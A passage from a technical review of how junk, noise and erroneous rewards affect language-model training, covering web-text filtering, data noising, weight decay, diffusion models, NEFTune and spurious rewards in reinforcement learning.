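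The researchers trained models with between 15 million and 1 billion weights on each dataset, for up to 100 billion tokens, so the longest runs passed over the sample about 150 times. They did a separate run for every combination of model size and training length, and tuned weight decay between 0.1 and 0.5. They scored each model by its average loss on three collections of good English text.

The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six datasets when little computing power was used and the best when the most was used. The smallest model showed no sign of ever doing better on unfiltered text than on text from the four looser filters. Models with at least 330 million weights did better on the unfiltered sample than on all five filtered datasets after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion weights trained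 on the unfiltered sample.

The filtered datasets may have been too small, because a model with 1 billion weights can easily memorise 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than in the RefinedWeb version, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results. But 100 million tokens is also very little for such a model. The experiment compares a small amount of good text, repeated many times, with a larger amount of mixed text, repeated less often.

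The mixed text contains everything that each filter kept, plus whatever useful text the filter wrongly removed. That extra useful text is enough to explain why the unfiltered sample did better, even if the true junk in it had no effect, so the comparison with filters cannot show that junk regularises.

### Random strings and shuffled documents

In a second experiment, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of artificial junk to the sample. For one kind, they invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random. For the other, they took web documents that were not in the sample and shuffled the words within each.

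Shuffled documents hurt the smallest model at every proportion tested. But in the model with 330 million weights, every mixture with shuffled documents did better than the plain sample after about 11 billion tokens of training, except the one with eight times as much junk as real text. Mohri and colleagues expect that mixture to overtake the plain sample too, since its loss was still falling at 100 billion tokens.

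The gain from adding shuffled documents is poor evidence of regularisation, because these documents still show which words occur together. Shuffled copies of documents already in the sample would have made a better test, because they would have added no new information about which words occur together.

Random strings contain no such facts, so they are the only one of the two kinds of junk that can test whether noise regularises. Models trained with them usually did slightly worse than those trained on the plain sample, and the gap shrank as the models grew. The exception was the mixture with one random token for every five real ones, which improved performance. Mohri and colleagues attribute this to "either a potential regularization effect or an unintended similarity to natural text", since the strings, like English, consist of short words separated by spaces.

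If the first reading is right, this is a rare case in which frozen noise helped a network that already had tuned weight decay. Memorising the strings might take up capacity that the network would otherwise use to memorise the sample. However, Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay only up to 0.5, and a model that repeats its data dozens of times may need more. They also did not test the second reading by using strings without spaces or word-like lengths, and they do not report how much the results vary between random starts.

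Shuffled documents had one measurable drawback. In a mixture with twice as much shuffled text as real text, the 330-million-weight model lost its advantage when the researchers scored only the first few tokens of each document. Before the first token, the model has no evidence of whether a document is shuffled, so it must assign probability to both possibilities. If two-thirds of the documents are shuffled, the limit derived above on the added loss is ln 3, or about 1.1, for a whole document. An ideal model would incur most of that loss in the opening words, before the text revealed which kind of document it was. Averaged over a thousand tokens, the loss is about 0.001 per token, which is negligible for most uses.

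### A simple model of capacity

Small models suffer from junk that large ones absorb. Mohri and colleagues reproduce this in a linear model that predicts several numbers at once. The data come from several tasks, some useful and some junk, whose inputs never overlap. The model's rank, r, is the number of independent patterns it can represent. Each task has one pattern with a strength σ, which depends on how common the task is and how much its outputs vary. The lowest possible error is

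sum of σ² over all patterns after the r strongest + unavoidable noise

Suppose two useful patterns have strengths 3 and 1, and a junk pattern has strength 2. A model of rank 2 learns the two strongest patterns, so the junk displaces the weaker useful one. Without the junk, the same model would learn both useful patterns. A model of rank 3 learns all three, so the junk does no harm.

This also suggests why random strings did less harm to small models than shuffled documents. Junk with nothing to learn has a strength of zero and takes up no capacity, whereas shuffled documents contain real patterns that compete for capacity with those of ordinary text. In this linear model, junk at best does no harm, so the improvement from 20% random strings would need a different explanation.

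### How much computing power unfiltered data would need

The original sample is tiny compared with the 240 trillion tokens of raw web text from which it came. To estimate what would happen at full scale, Mohri and colleagues varied the size of the sample and of the model, up to 10 billion tokens and 7 billion weights, and compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb. For a model with 1 billion weights, they recorded how many passes over the unfiltered text it took to beat the best result from the filtered version:

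| Size of the unfiltered sample | Passes needed | Tokens of training |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | about 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | about 10 | 100 billion |

A sample 15 times as large therefore needed about 150 times as much training. For a model with 80 million weights, training on unfiltered text beat training on filtered text with the smallest sample, but the researchers extrapolated that it never would with the largest. Bigger models needed fewer passes over the data.

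If these trends extend to the full 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would start to beat RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs so far used about 5 × 10²⁶, 2,000 times fewer, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. They reached the 10³⁰ figure both by fixing the ratio of training tokens to weights at 600 and by fixing the number of passes over the data at four. The first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion weights trained for 42 passes over the web, and the second a model with about 170 trillion weights.

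The two estimates use the same measurements, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The full archive is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample tested. The projection also uses one particular filter, and a better one would move the crossing point further away.

### Evidence for filtering at ordinary scale

At the scales developers now use, filtering usually helps. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of publicly available model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations, newer datasets made training 12.0 times as efficient and newer models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The newer datasets also drew on broader collections of web pages and used better text extraction, so filtering accounts for only part of the gain from newer data.

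In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, the 1-billion-weight model trained on unfiltered text overtook the one trained on RefinedWeb after about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is less computation than Patel and Han used. The two results are compatible because Mohri and colleagues applied each filter only to a small sample of the web, while developers can filter much more of it and still have plenty of text. Unfiltered data is better only when computing power is large relative to the supply of good text.

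According to Mohri and colleagues, Goyal and others showed in 2024 that the best filter for models of images and captions becomes less strict as computing power grows. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) found that a GPT-like language model did worse on many tasks when the filter was too aggressive. The proposed reason is that a quality score only approximates what makes text useful, so selecting very hard for a high score favours text that benefits from the score's flaws.

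Repeating good text can also be better than adding poor text. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues studied this trade-off at several levels of computing power in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. According to the summary in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), they found that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset can beat a single pass over an unfiltered one ten times as large. Mohri and colleagues reply that this holds when computing power is low, and that Fang and colleagues only speculate about high computing power.

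In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (September 2026) trained models with 80 million weights on mixtures of DCLM-Baseline and the raw web text behind it. At any given number of passes, a larger share of raw text raised the loss. But too much repetition outweighed the benefit of filtering, as one pass over 1.6 billion raw tokens beat 32 passes over 50 million filtered ones. The researchers expect a moderate filter with moderate repetition to do better than either extreme.

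Their results also test the regularisation argument fairly directly. If junk prevented overfitting, models trained on raw text should suffer less when the text is repeated. Instead, ordinary models trained on at least half raw text seemed to get worse slightly faster as repetition increased. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, the share of raw text did not clearly affect the harm from repetition. Mixing in fresh, good web text seemed to reduce overfitting to repeated academic papers, but not to repeated computer code. Jha and colleagues suggest that the fresh text helped because it resembled the papers. If so, the benefit came from relevant content.

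Mixture-of-experts models also overfitted sooner. Repetition clearly hurt the smallest ones after four passes, but hurt ordinary models with the same number of active weights only after eight. Mohri and colleagues tested only ordinary models, so their estimate of 10³⁰ operations may not apply to this now common design. Because repetition harms mixture-of-experts models more, they might benefit from looser filters sooner, but no experiment has tested that at large scale.

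### Better filters and the value of discarded text

If models trained on unfiltered text do better because filters discard useful documents, a more accurate filter should provide the same benefit without the junk. Two papers from 2026 support this. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaced the usual rules and classifiers with a language model that reads the raw code of each web page and either extracts the useful text or discards the page. From the same web pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the DCLM filter. Models with 157 million to 2.9 billion weights had up to 12.9% lower loss per byte of text when trained on this data than when trained on the standard filtered datasets.

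*Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) applied a more precise filter to web documents that a standard quality score had ranked below the top tier, keeping about a tenth of them. At every level of computing power tested, models trained on this selection were better at reasoning and coding than those trained on the whole top tier, with a loss 13.7% lower on two coding tests. After the same filtering, documents from still lower tiers, which developers often discard entirely, also produced models that were better at coding than those trained on the top tier.

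Both papers show that strict filters waste good text, but neither compares its method with unfiltered data in models large enough and trained long enough to meet the conditions Mohri and colleagues describe. Mohri and colleagues suggest that adding text written by a language model could help show why poor text is useful. If poor text is useful mainly for the information in it, the artificial text should only delay the point at which unfiltered data outperforms filtered data, but if poor text is mainly a regulariser, artificial text "may be strictly better".

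Some developers now adjust how often each kind of text appears in training instead of applying a single cut-off. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, describes how the Marin project sorted its documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, then ran about a thousand small training experiments to estimate how often to draw from each group. Held calls some of the lower-quality documents "still useful" because models will have to process messy text when people use them. This argument for matching training data to later use does not depend on regularisation.

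### Stored facts and false statements

A model could lose many rare facts without its average loss rising much, because a fact that appears in only a few documents has almost no effect on the average. Ru and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li, using artificial data in 2024, found that low-quality data can reduce the amount of knowledge a model stores, sometimes by a factor of up to 20. Mohri and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, because junk competes for capacity when a model is too small. However, none of their main measurements counts stored facts, so they don't show whether a large model trained on junk-filled data remembers rare facts as well as one trained on clean data.

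False statements harm a language model more than gibberish does. Random strings change which inputs the model sees, and a large model can learn to treat them separately. But a page stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen looks like any other page, so the model learns the wrong answer from it. Mislabelled pictures likewise harmed image classifiers far more than random static did.

Mohri and colleagues argue that web pages contradicting the correct answer to a question are rare. They searched Common Crawl for documents matching questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and asked a language model whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics, the averages were 2.80 and 0.23.

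Their theory gives a formula for how much a filter could gain. It treats a trained model as one that answers in proportion to the similar documents it has seen. If a share P of those documents gives the right answer, a filter lowers the loss by

−ln[P + (1 − P) × w/c]

where w and c are the shares of wrong and correct documents that the filter keeps. The filter helps only if w is smaller than c. In the astronomy example P is about 0.94, so even a filter that removed every wrong document and no correct one would lower the loss by only 0.07. A filter that kept 1% of the correct documents and 2% of the wrong ones would raise it by about 0.06. The survey covered only four subjects and chose topics with rare keywords, so it may understate how common errors are on subjects that attract misinformation.

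### Toxic text that teaches a concept

Developers also filter out insults and hate speech, and here too some "bad" data can be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They then trained further models on the same amount of clean text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, which made up between 5% and 25% of the data. They trained each version twice.

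A network has far more concepts to represent than its internal activations have dimensions, so the directions that represent different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure this by the largest overlap between one concept's direction and any other's, where 0 means none and 1 means that the directions coincide. In a very small transformer, the overlap for a rare pattern fell sharply as they added more examples of it. They hypothesised that more examples of toxicity would likewise give it a more distinct direction.

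In the larger models, simple classifiers fitted to the internal activations were better at recognising toxic text after pretraining with 4chan posts, by an average of 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. A clearer toxic direction in the activations makes toxicity easier to suppress. One method, called steering, shifts the activations away from that direction while the model generates text. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100.

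| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan posts made the model more toxic without treatment but less toxic with any of these treatments. Strong steering damaged the model's general ability, raising its loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, but weak steering raised it only to 2.65. The weakly steered model was less toxic than a strongly steered model trained without the posts, and also had a lower loss (2.65 compared with 2.88). Steering worked best when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data, and a larger share made the output somewhat more toxic again.

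The 4chan posts helped because they are accurate examples of toxic language, so the same amount of random text should not have this effect. Moderate amounts of 4chan text also raised scores on MMLU, but this is not clear evidence of regularisation, because those models trained on up to 5.6 billion more tokens than the clean one and the posts added a style of writing that the clean text lacked. Li and colleagues did not train a model with the same amount of harmless forum posts, so their results don't show whether the toxic content mattered for those scores.

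## Experiments that add noise to language-model training on purpose

Leaving junk in web text rarely seems to regularise a language model. Deliberately adding noise to good text is most likely to help where overfitting is a real risk. This includes training on the same text many times and fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a small dataset.

### Random words as smoothing

The idea comes from models that count words. A bigram model estimates the probability of a word from how often it followed the previous word in the training text, so it gives zero probability to any pair that never occurred. The usual remedy is smoothing, which mixes in each word's overall frequency. Xie, Wang and colleagues showed in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models* (2017) that replacing words at random has the same effect.

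Suppose training replaces each word of the context with probability γ, and draws the replacement according to how common each word is. The next word, which the model has to predict, stays correct. A share γ of the occurrences of any word are then replacements in random places, where the next word has nothing to do with it. The average estimate becomes

(1 − γ) × p(next word | previous word) + γ × p(next word)

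which is exactly a smoothed bigram model. For example, take a text of 10,000 words in which "green" appears 20 times, "tea" 50 times and "hill" 100 times. "Tea" follows "green" five times and "hill" never does. With γ = 0.2, the probability of "tea" after "green" falls from 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.201. The probability of "hill" rises from zero to 0.002.

The correction does not shrink as the training text grows. If "tea" really follows "green" a quarter of the time, a model trained with this noise would still give it a probability of 0.201 after training on a billion words. Like the ridge penalty in linear regression, smoothing helps when the data are too sparse to give reliable estimates, but it makes predictions worse when the estimates are already reliable.

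Xie and colleagues also tried replacing words with a blank. Averaging over the possible placements of the blanks mixes predictions from the full context with predictions from parts of it. But the blanks are marked in the input, so a network with unlimited capacity could still memorise what follows each intact passage. Blanks regularise only because a real network uses the same weights for intact passages and passages with blanks.

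The experiments tested both kinds of noise on recurrent networks, with new noise drawn at every epoch. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 80 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words.

| Noise | Penn Treebank (0.9 million words), with tuned dropout | Text8 (15 million words), no dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 123.6 |
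| Blanks | 75.5 | 110.7 |
| Random words | 76.1 | 111.3 |
| Refined replacement | 73.4 | 110.6 |

Replacing words with blanks lowered perplexity by about 10% without dropout and by less than 3% with it, although the two comparisons also used different datasets and network sizes. The refined version uses knowledge of language to choose replacement words. For example, it rarely chooses "Francisco", which is a common word but makes a poor replacement in most places because it nearly always follows "San".

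### What weight decay achieves on repeated text

Developers used to train large language models on most of their text only once. Computing power is now growing faster than the supply of good text, so researchers have begun to study repeated training on the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

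Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay together with the step size and the number of epochs. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for the two largest. Larger models now always did better, and the trend pointed to a loss of 3.43 for an extremely large one. They estimate that the standard method would need 2.3 times as much text to reach that loss, and 2.1 times as much to match the largest model they trained.

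Any experiment on repeated text that keeps weight decay at 0.1 therefore compares noise with a badly under-regularised model.

### Diffusion language models

Much of the recent interest in noise comes from diffusion language models. Image diffusion models learn to remove random static, but it is unclear what adding a little static to a word would mean. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes a widely used alternative called masking, which replaces tokens with a special blank. Training hides a random share of each passage, anywhere from almost none to all of it, and the network predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on either side. To generate text, the network starts with a fully masked passage and fills in a few tokens at a time.

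Each time a passage is repeated, a diffusion model trains on it with a newly drawn random mask. A passage of ten tokens has 1,024 possible masked versions, whereas an ordinary model predicts each token from the same preceding tokens at every epoch. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind on up to 100 million different tokens. The best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. Repeated text was nearly as good as new text for about four epochs with ordinary models and about 100 with diffusion models.

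Diffusion models eventually overfit too. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models for up to 1,000 epochs and saw the loss on new text rise when the model was large enough and the training set small enough. They also estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as much computation as ordinary ones to reach their best performance.

### Masking, dropout and weight decay in ordinary models

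Besides being trained with noise, diffusion models differ from ordinary ones by using context from both sides and learning to predict tokens in any order. To isolate the effect of noise, several groups masked some of the input to ordinary models while still training them to predict the correct next token, and got conflicting results.

Prabhudesai and colleagues found that loss did not improve with masked tokens or with dropout in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions. Training an ordinary model on each text in 16 different word orders instead brought its loss close to that of a diffusion model. They conclude that diffusion models benefit from being trained to make many different predictions. Ni and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on a billion tokens repeated 96 times. Masking 10% of the input helped, but heavy masking ruined the model. Dropout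 also helped, though neither method performed as well as diffusion.

In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that masking closed almost the whole gap. They trained models with 600 million weights on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs and tested them on six sets of questions.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% |
| Ordinary, masked input | 48.0% |
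| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Gao and colleagues drew a new masking share for every passage, as diffusion training does, while Ni and colleagues fixed the share for each run, which may explain part of the disagreement. More important for the regularisation argument, stronger weight decay and dropout each improved results more than twice as much as masking did. Gao and colleagues tested each method separately, so their results do not show whether masking adds anything to the other two.

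Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the combination in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by training models on 100 million tokens of web text. They tuned the ordinary models' weight decay, step size and number of epochs for each model size. The table shows the loss on new text.

| Training | 140 million weights | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
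| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Ordinary, strong weight decay and masking | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

With standard weight decay, the middle-sized diffusion model's loss was 0.28 lower than the ordinary model's. Tuning the weight decay lowered the ordinary model's loss by 0.46, more than enough to make up the difference. The diffusion models may be slightly better than the table suggests, because their measured loss is an upper bound on the true loss and they used weight decay tuned for ordinary models. Still, most of the reported advantage of diffusion came from comparing it with poorly regularised ordinary models.

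The last row adds a second term to the loss:

loss on the intact passage + 0.4 × loss on a masked copy

The masked copy hides a random share of the tokens, up to half. Masking lowered the loss at all five model sizes tested and with every random seed. The average gain was 0.006 for the smallest model, with 72 million weights, and 0.03 for the largest, with 1.4 billion, whose loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Gains were similar on computer code, even though the settings were tuned only on web text.

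This is some of the best evidence that fresh noise can help a network that is already well regularised. The models were trained with tuned weight decay and 10% dropout, and with five seeds per size, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Masking doubles the work per step, but extra epochs would probably not have given the ordinary models the same gain, because Xu and colleagues had already tuned the number of epochs. But the effect is small. In the middle-sized model, weight decay and the accompanying tuning lowered the loss about 26 times as much as masking did afterwards.

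Masking plausibly helps by making memorisation harder. A rare name can identify a passage, which lets a model recall the next word without learning anything general. If the name is sometimes hidden, the model has to rely on other clues. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this in a simplified model. In their largest real model, the biggest improvements often came where a common word followed a rare name, a broken word or a mixture of scripts.

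The effect on practical tests is less clear. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but random guessing gives 50%. On the other tests, accuracy changed by at most about two points.

### Fresh variation without errors

Training data can also vary from epoch to epoch without corrupting the text. Training usually joins documents and cuts them into passages of equal length. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) compared three ways of presenting a billion tokens to a model with 1.5 billion weights: the same passages in the same order, the same passages in a new order, and new passages made by shuffling the documents and cutting them again.

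| Presentation at each epoch | Loss, batches of 64 passages | Loss, batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Same passages, same order | 3.011 | 3.205 |
| Same passages, new order | 2.977 | 3.124 |
| New passages | 2.971 | 3.064 |

New passages lowered the loss by 0.06 with large batches but by only 0.006 with small ones. Min attributes much of the advantage of small batches to their randomness, which acts as a regulariser. Weight decay also mattered less with small batches. At the best batch size, the weight decay value that worked best for one epoch was still the best after 20.

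These methods therefore partly replace one another, so the order in which researchers add them affects how useful each one looks. Xu and colleagues matched the token count of Min's small batches but did not cut new passages at every epoch. Cutting new passages each epoch would be a natural next test of masking, since it provides variety without hiding any information from the model.

### When text is plentiful

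The case for noise weakens when a model sees each text only once. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and found that repetition adds roughly

P × R × N/U

to the loss, where R is the number of epochs after the first, N is the number of weights and U is the number of different tokens. The constant P measures how readily the models overfit. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. With a single epoch, R is zero and the whole term disappears, so a regulariser has no repetition damage to prevent. The same analysis predicts how much computation it takes for strong weight decay to overtake the standard amount. With less computation than that, the stronger setting makes the model worse.

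Diffusion models show a similar reversal. At the model size that Prabhudesai and colleagues considered best for a single epoch, the diffusion model had a loss of 10.65, compared with 7.07 for the ordinary model. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 possible tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the diffusion model had learned almost nothing. Ni and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on 96 billion tokens, counting repeats. The diffusion model did better when half a billion of the tokens were unique, and the ordinary model did better when all 96 billion were.

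These comparisons exaggerate the harm from noise itself. Diffusion models also learn more slowly because their training scores only the hidden tokens, about half of each passage on average, and because they have to learn many kinds of prediction. The tests of masking in ordinary models all used repeated text, so they do not show how much masking would hurt performance in a single epoch.

### Noise on word embeddings in fine-tuning

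Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough for a large model to memorise. Weight decay may be a poorer substitute for noise during fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues found that weight decay did not help when they continued training a pretrained model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, possibly because shrinking the weights also erodes what the model has already learned.

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added noise to the embeddings of a language model's input tokens. If an example has L tokens and each embedding has d numbers, every number receives fresh noise of

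α/√(Ld) × a random number between −1 and 1

They tried α from 5 to 15. The noise on a whole example has a typical length of α/√3 regardless of the number of tokens, so each token in a longer example receives less. With α = 5 and d = 4,096, the noise on each number is at most 0.011 in a 50-token example and 0.0035 in a 512-token one. In a check on 5,200 examples, noise in this range never moved a token's embedding closer to a different token's embedding than to its own original position.

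"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" fine-tuned LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion weights, on four sets of instructions and answers. Each resulting model then answered the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than one from an older OpenAI model.

| Fine-tuning data | Win rate without noise | Win rate with noise | Answer length without noise (characters) | Answer length with noise |
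|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% | 64.7% | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% | 79.6% | 864 | 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.7% | 76.3% | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% | 70.6% | 1,101 | 1,694 |

The noise also raised the win rate of a 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2 from 75% to 89%. Scores on four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness stayed about the same. The noise therefore seems to have changed how the models answered more than it changed their knowledge.

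There is some direct evidence that noise reduced overfitting. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on its own training data and a slightly lower loss on another instruction dataset. It also reproduced less of the wording of the training answers. Jain and colleagues suggest that it learned fewer accidental features of the dataset, such as formatting and answer length, and kept more of the pretrained model's behaviour.

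However, the answers became much longer, and both human and machine judges tend to prefer long answers. The gain was by far the largest for Alpaca, whose training answers average only 270 characters. Jain and colleagues tried to separate length from quality with LLaMA-1, an earlier model, fine-tuned on Alpaca:

| Method | Win rate | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 32.4% | 375 |
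| No noise, with a request for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.0% | 621 |
| No noise, with the model prevented from stopping early | 38.6% | 1,111 |
| Noise | 62.0% | 1,058 |

Simply asking the model trained without noise for longer answers produced about half of the gain, though its answers were still much shorter than those of the model trained with noise. Forcing it to keep writing made its answers equally long but added few wins. Length alone is therefore not enough to explain the gain, but forcing a model to write past the end of its answer is a weak comparison. Fine-tuning without noise on longer answers to the same instructions would be a fairer comparison.

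The size of the gain also depends on the judge. Noise raised the Alpaca win rate by 35 points when GPT-4 was the judge, but by 14 points when ChatGPT was. The researchers themselves compared 140 pairs of answers from models trained with and without noise, shown in random order, and preferred the model trained with noise in 75% of the cases that were not draws. GPT-4 chose that model in 93% of such comparisons.

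In most of the main comparisons, Jain and colleagues chose the best of three noise levels using AlpacaEval itself. With 805 instructions, a win rate has a sampling error of nearly two points, so this choice cannot explain the largest gains. The choice matters more for the smaller gains with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed model. The best noise level raised the Alpaca win rate from 26.7% to 31.4% for a 7-billion-weight model, and from 41.1% to 43.1% for a 30-billion-weight model.

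Bishop's slope penalty does not explain the results well. The penalty should be nine times as strong at α = 15 as at α = 5, but the win rates on Alpaca, with ChatGPT as the judge, were 62.6% at α = 5, 61.2% at 10 and 61.9% at 15. They changed just as little on the other two datasets tested. The strength of the noise also made little difference in the experiment with noise in an image generator for tissue pictures. Jain and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation for why the method works.

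"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" compares random embedding noise with FreeLB, which searches for the small change to the embeddings that disrupts the model most. On Evol-Instruct with LLaMA-1, FreeLB raised the win rate from 62.3% to 63.5%, and random noise raised it to 67.5%. But most runs used fixed settings because computing power was limited. Fewer epochs, a different step size or ordinary dropout might also have kept the models from copying the short answers in the Alpaca training data.

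## Post-training language models on wrong answers and wrong rewards

After pretraining, developers train language models further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a program rewards the good ones. Since 2025, several papers have reported that models improve even when the rewards are wrong or random. Later evidence mostly points to causes other than the noise itself, so these results don't strongly support the idea that noise is useful.

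### How a checker's errors affect learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems or coding tasks with tests. The model writes a group of answers to each question, often 8 or 16, and the checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then computes an advantage for each answer:

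(r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the checker accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one has −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect.

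Checkers sometimes reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes four configurations of common maths checkers that accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the reference answer. Tests for code more often make the opposite mistake and accept wrong programs. The reference answer may also be wrong.

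Suppose a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns 0.5 more than a wrong one on average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this difference, J, controls learning. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Right answers then have an average advantage J/σ higher than wrong ones, and each step changes p in proportion to

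−(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

When half the answers are wrong, J/σ is 2 for a perfect checker and about 1 for this checker, so the model learns about half as fast with this one. When J is 0, right and wrong answers get the same reward on average, and learning stops. When J is negative, wrong answers get more reward and the model gets worse. Learning also stops if p, the share of wrong answers, is 1, because there are no right answers to reward.

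In this theory, training eventually reaches perfect accuracy whenever J is above zero, and noise affects only the speed. False rejections matter most near the end of training. Reducing the remaining errors tenfold multiplies the number of steps by about three without false rejections and by ten with them.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on Python tasks. As predicted, accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean run after two epochs. Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 20.8% with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances.

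The formula may explain why false acceptances do more harm here. Suppose 80% of answers are wrong. A checker that accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J/σ of 0.82. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has the same J but a J/σ of only 0.63, because accepting so many wrong answers makes the rewards more variable.

Noise never helps in this theory, because J is highest when the checker makes no errors. However, the theory covers only the model's performance on its training questions and leaves out overfitting, so it cannot rule out a regularising effect. Many developers add an explicit regulariser that penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. Gupta and Joshi note that accuracy then settles at a level that depends on J, so noise can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning.

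### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
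| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

For the third row, they kept only questions on which the original model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded answers that matched that wrong answer. The coin toss set the reward regardless of the answer.

These gains carried over poorly to other models and to a newer test. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, mostly stayed the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewarding anything other than the right answer changed the Qwen model's accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and rewarding the right answer worked clearly better.

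Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers, even though it could not run the code. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, and it was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with any of the rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training, a gain of 15 points, compared with 21.4 from random rewards.

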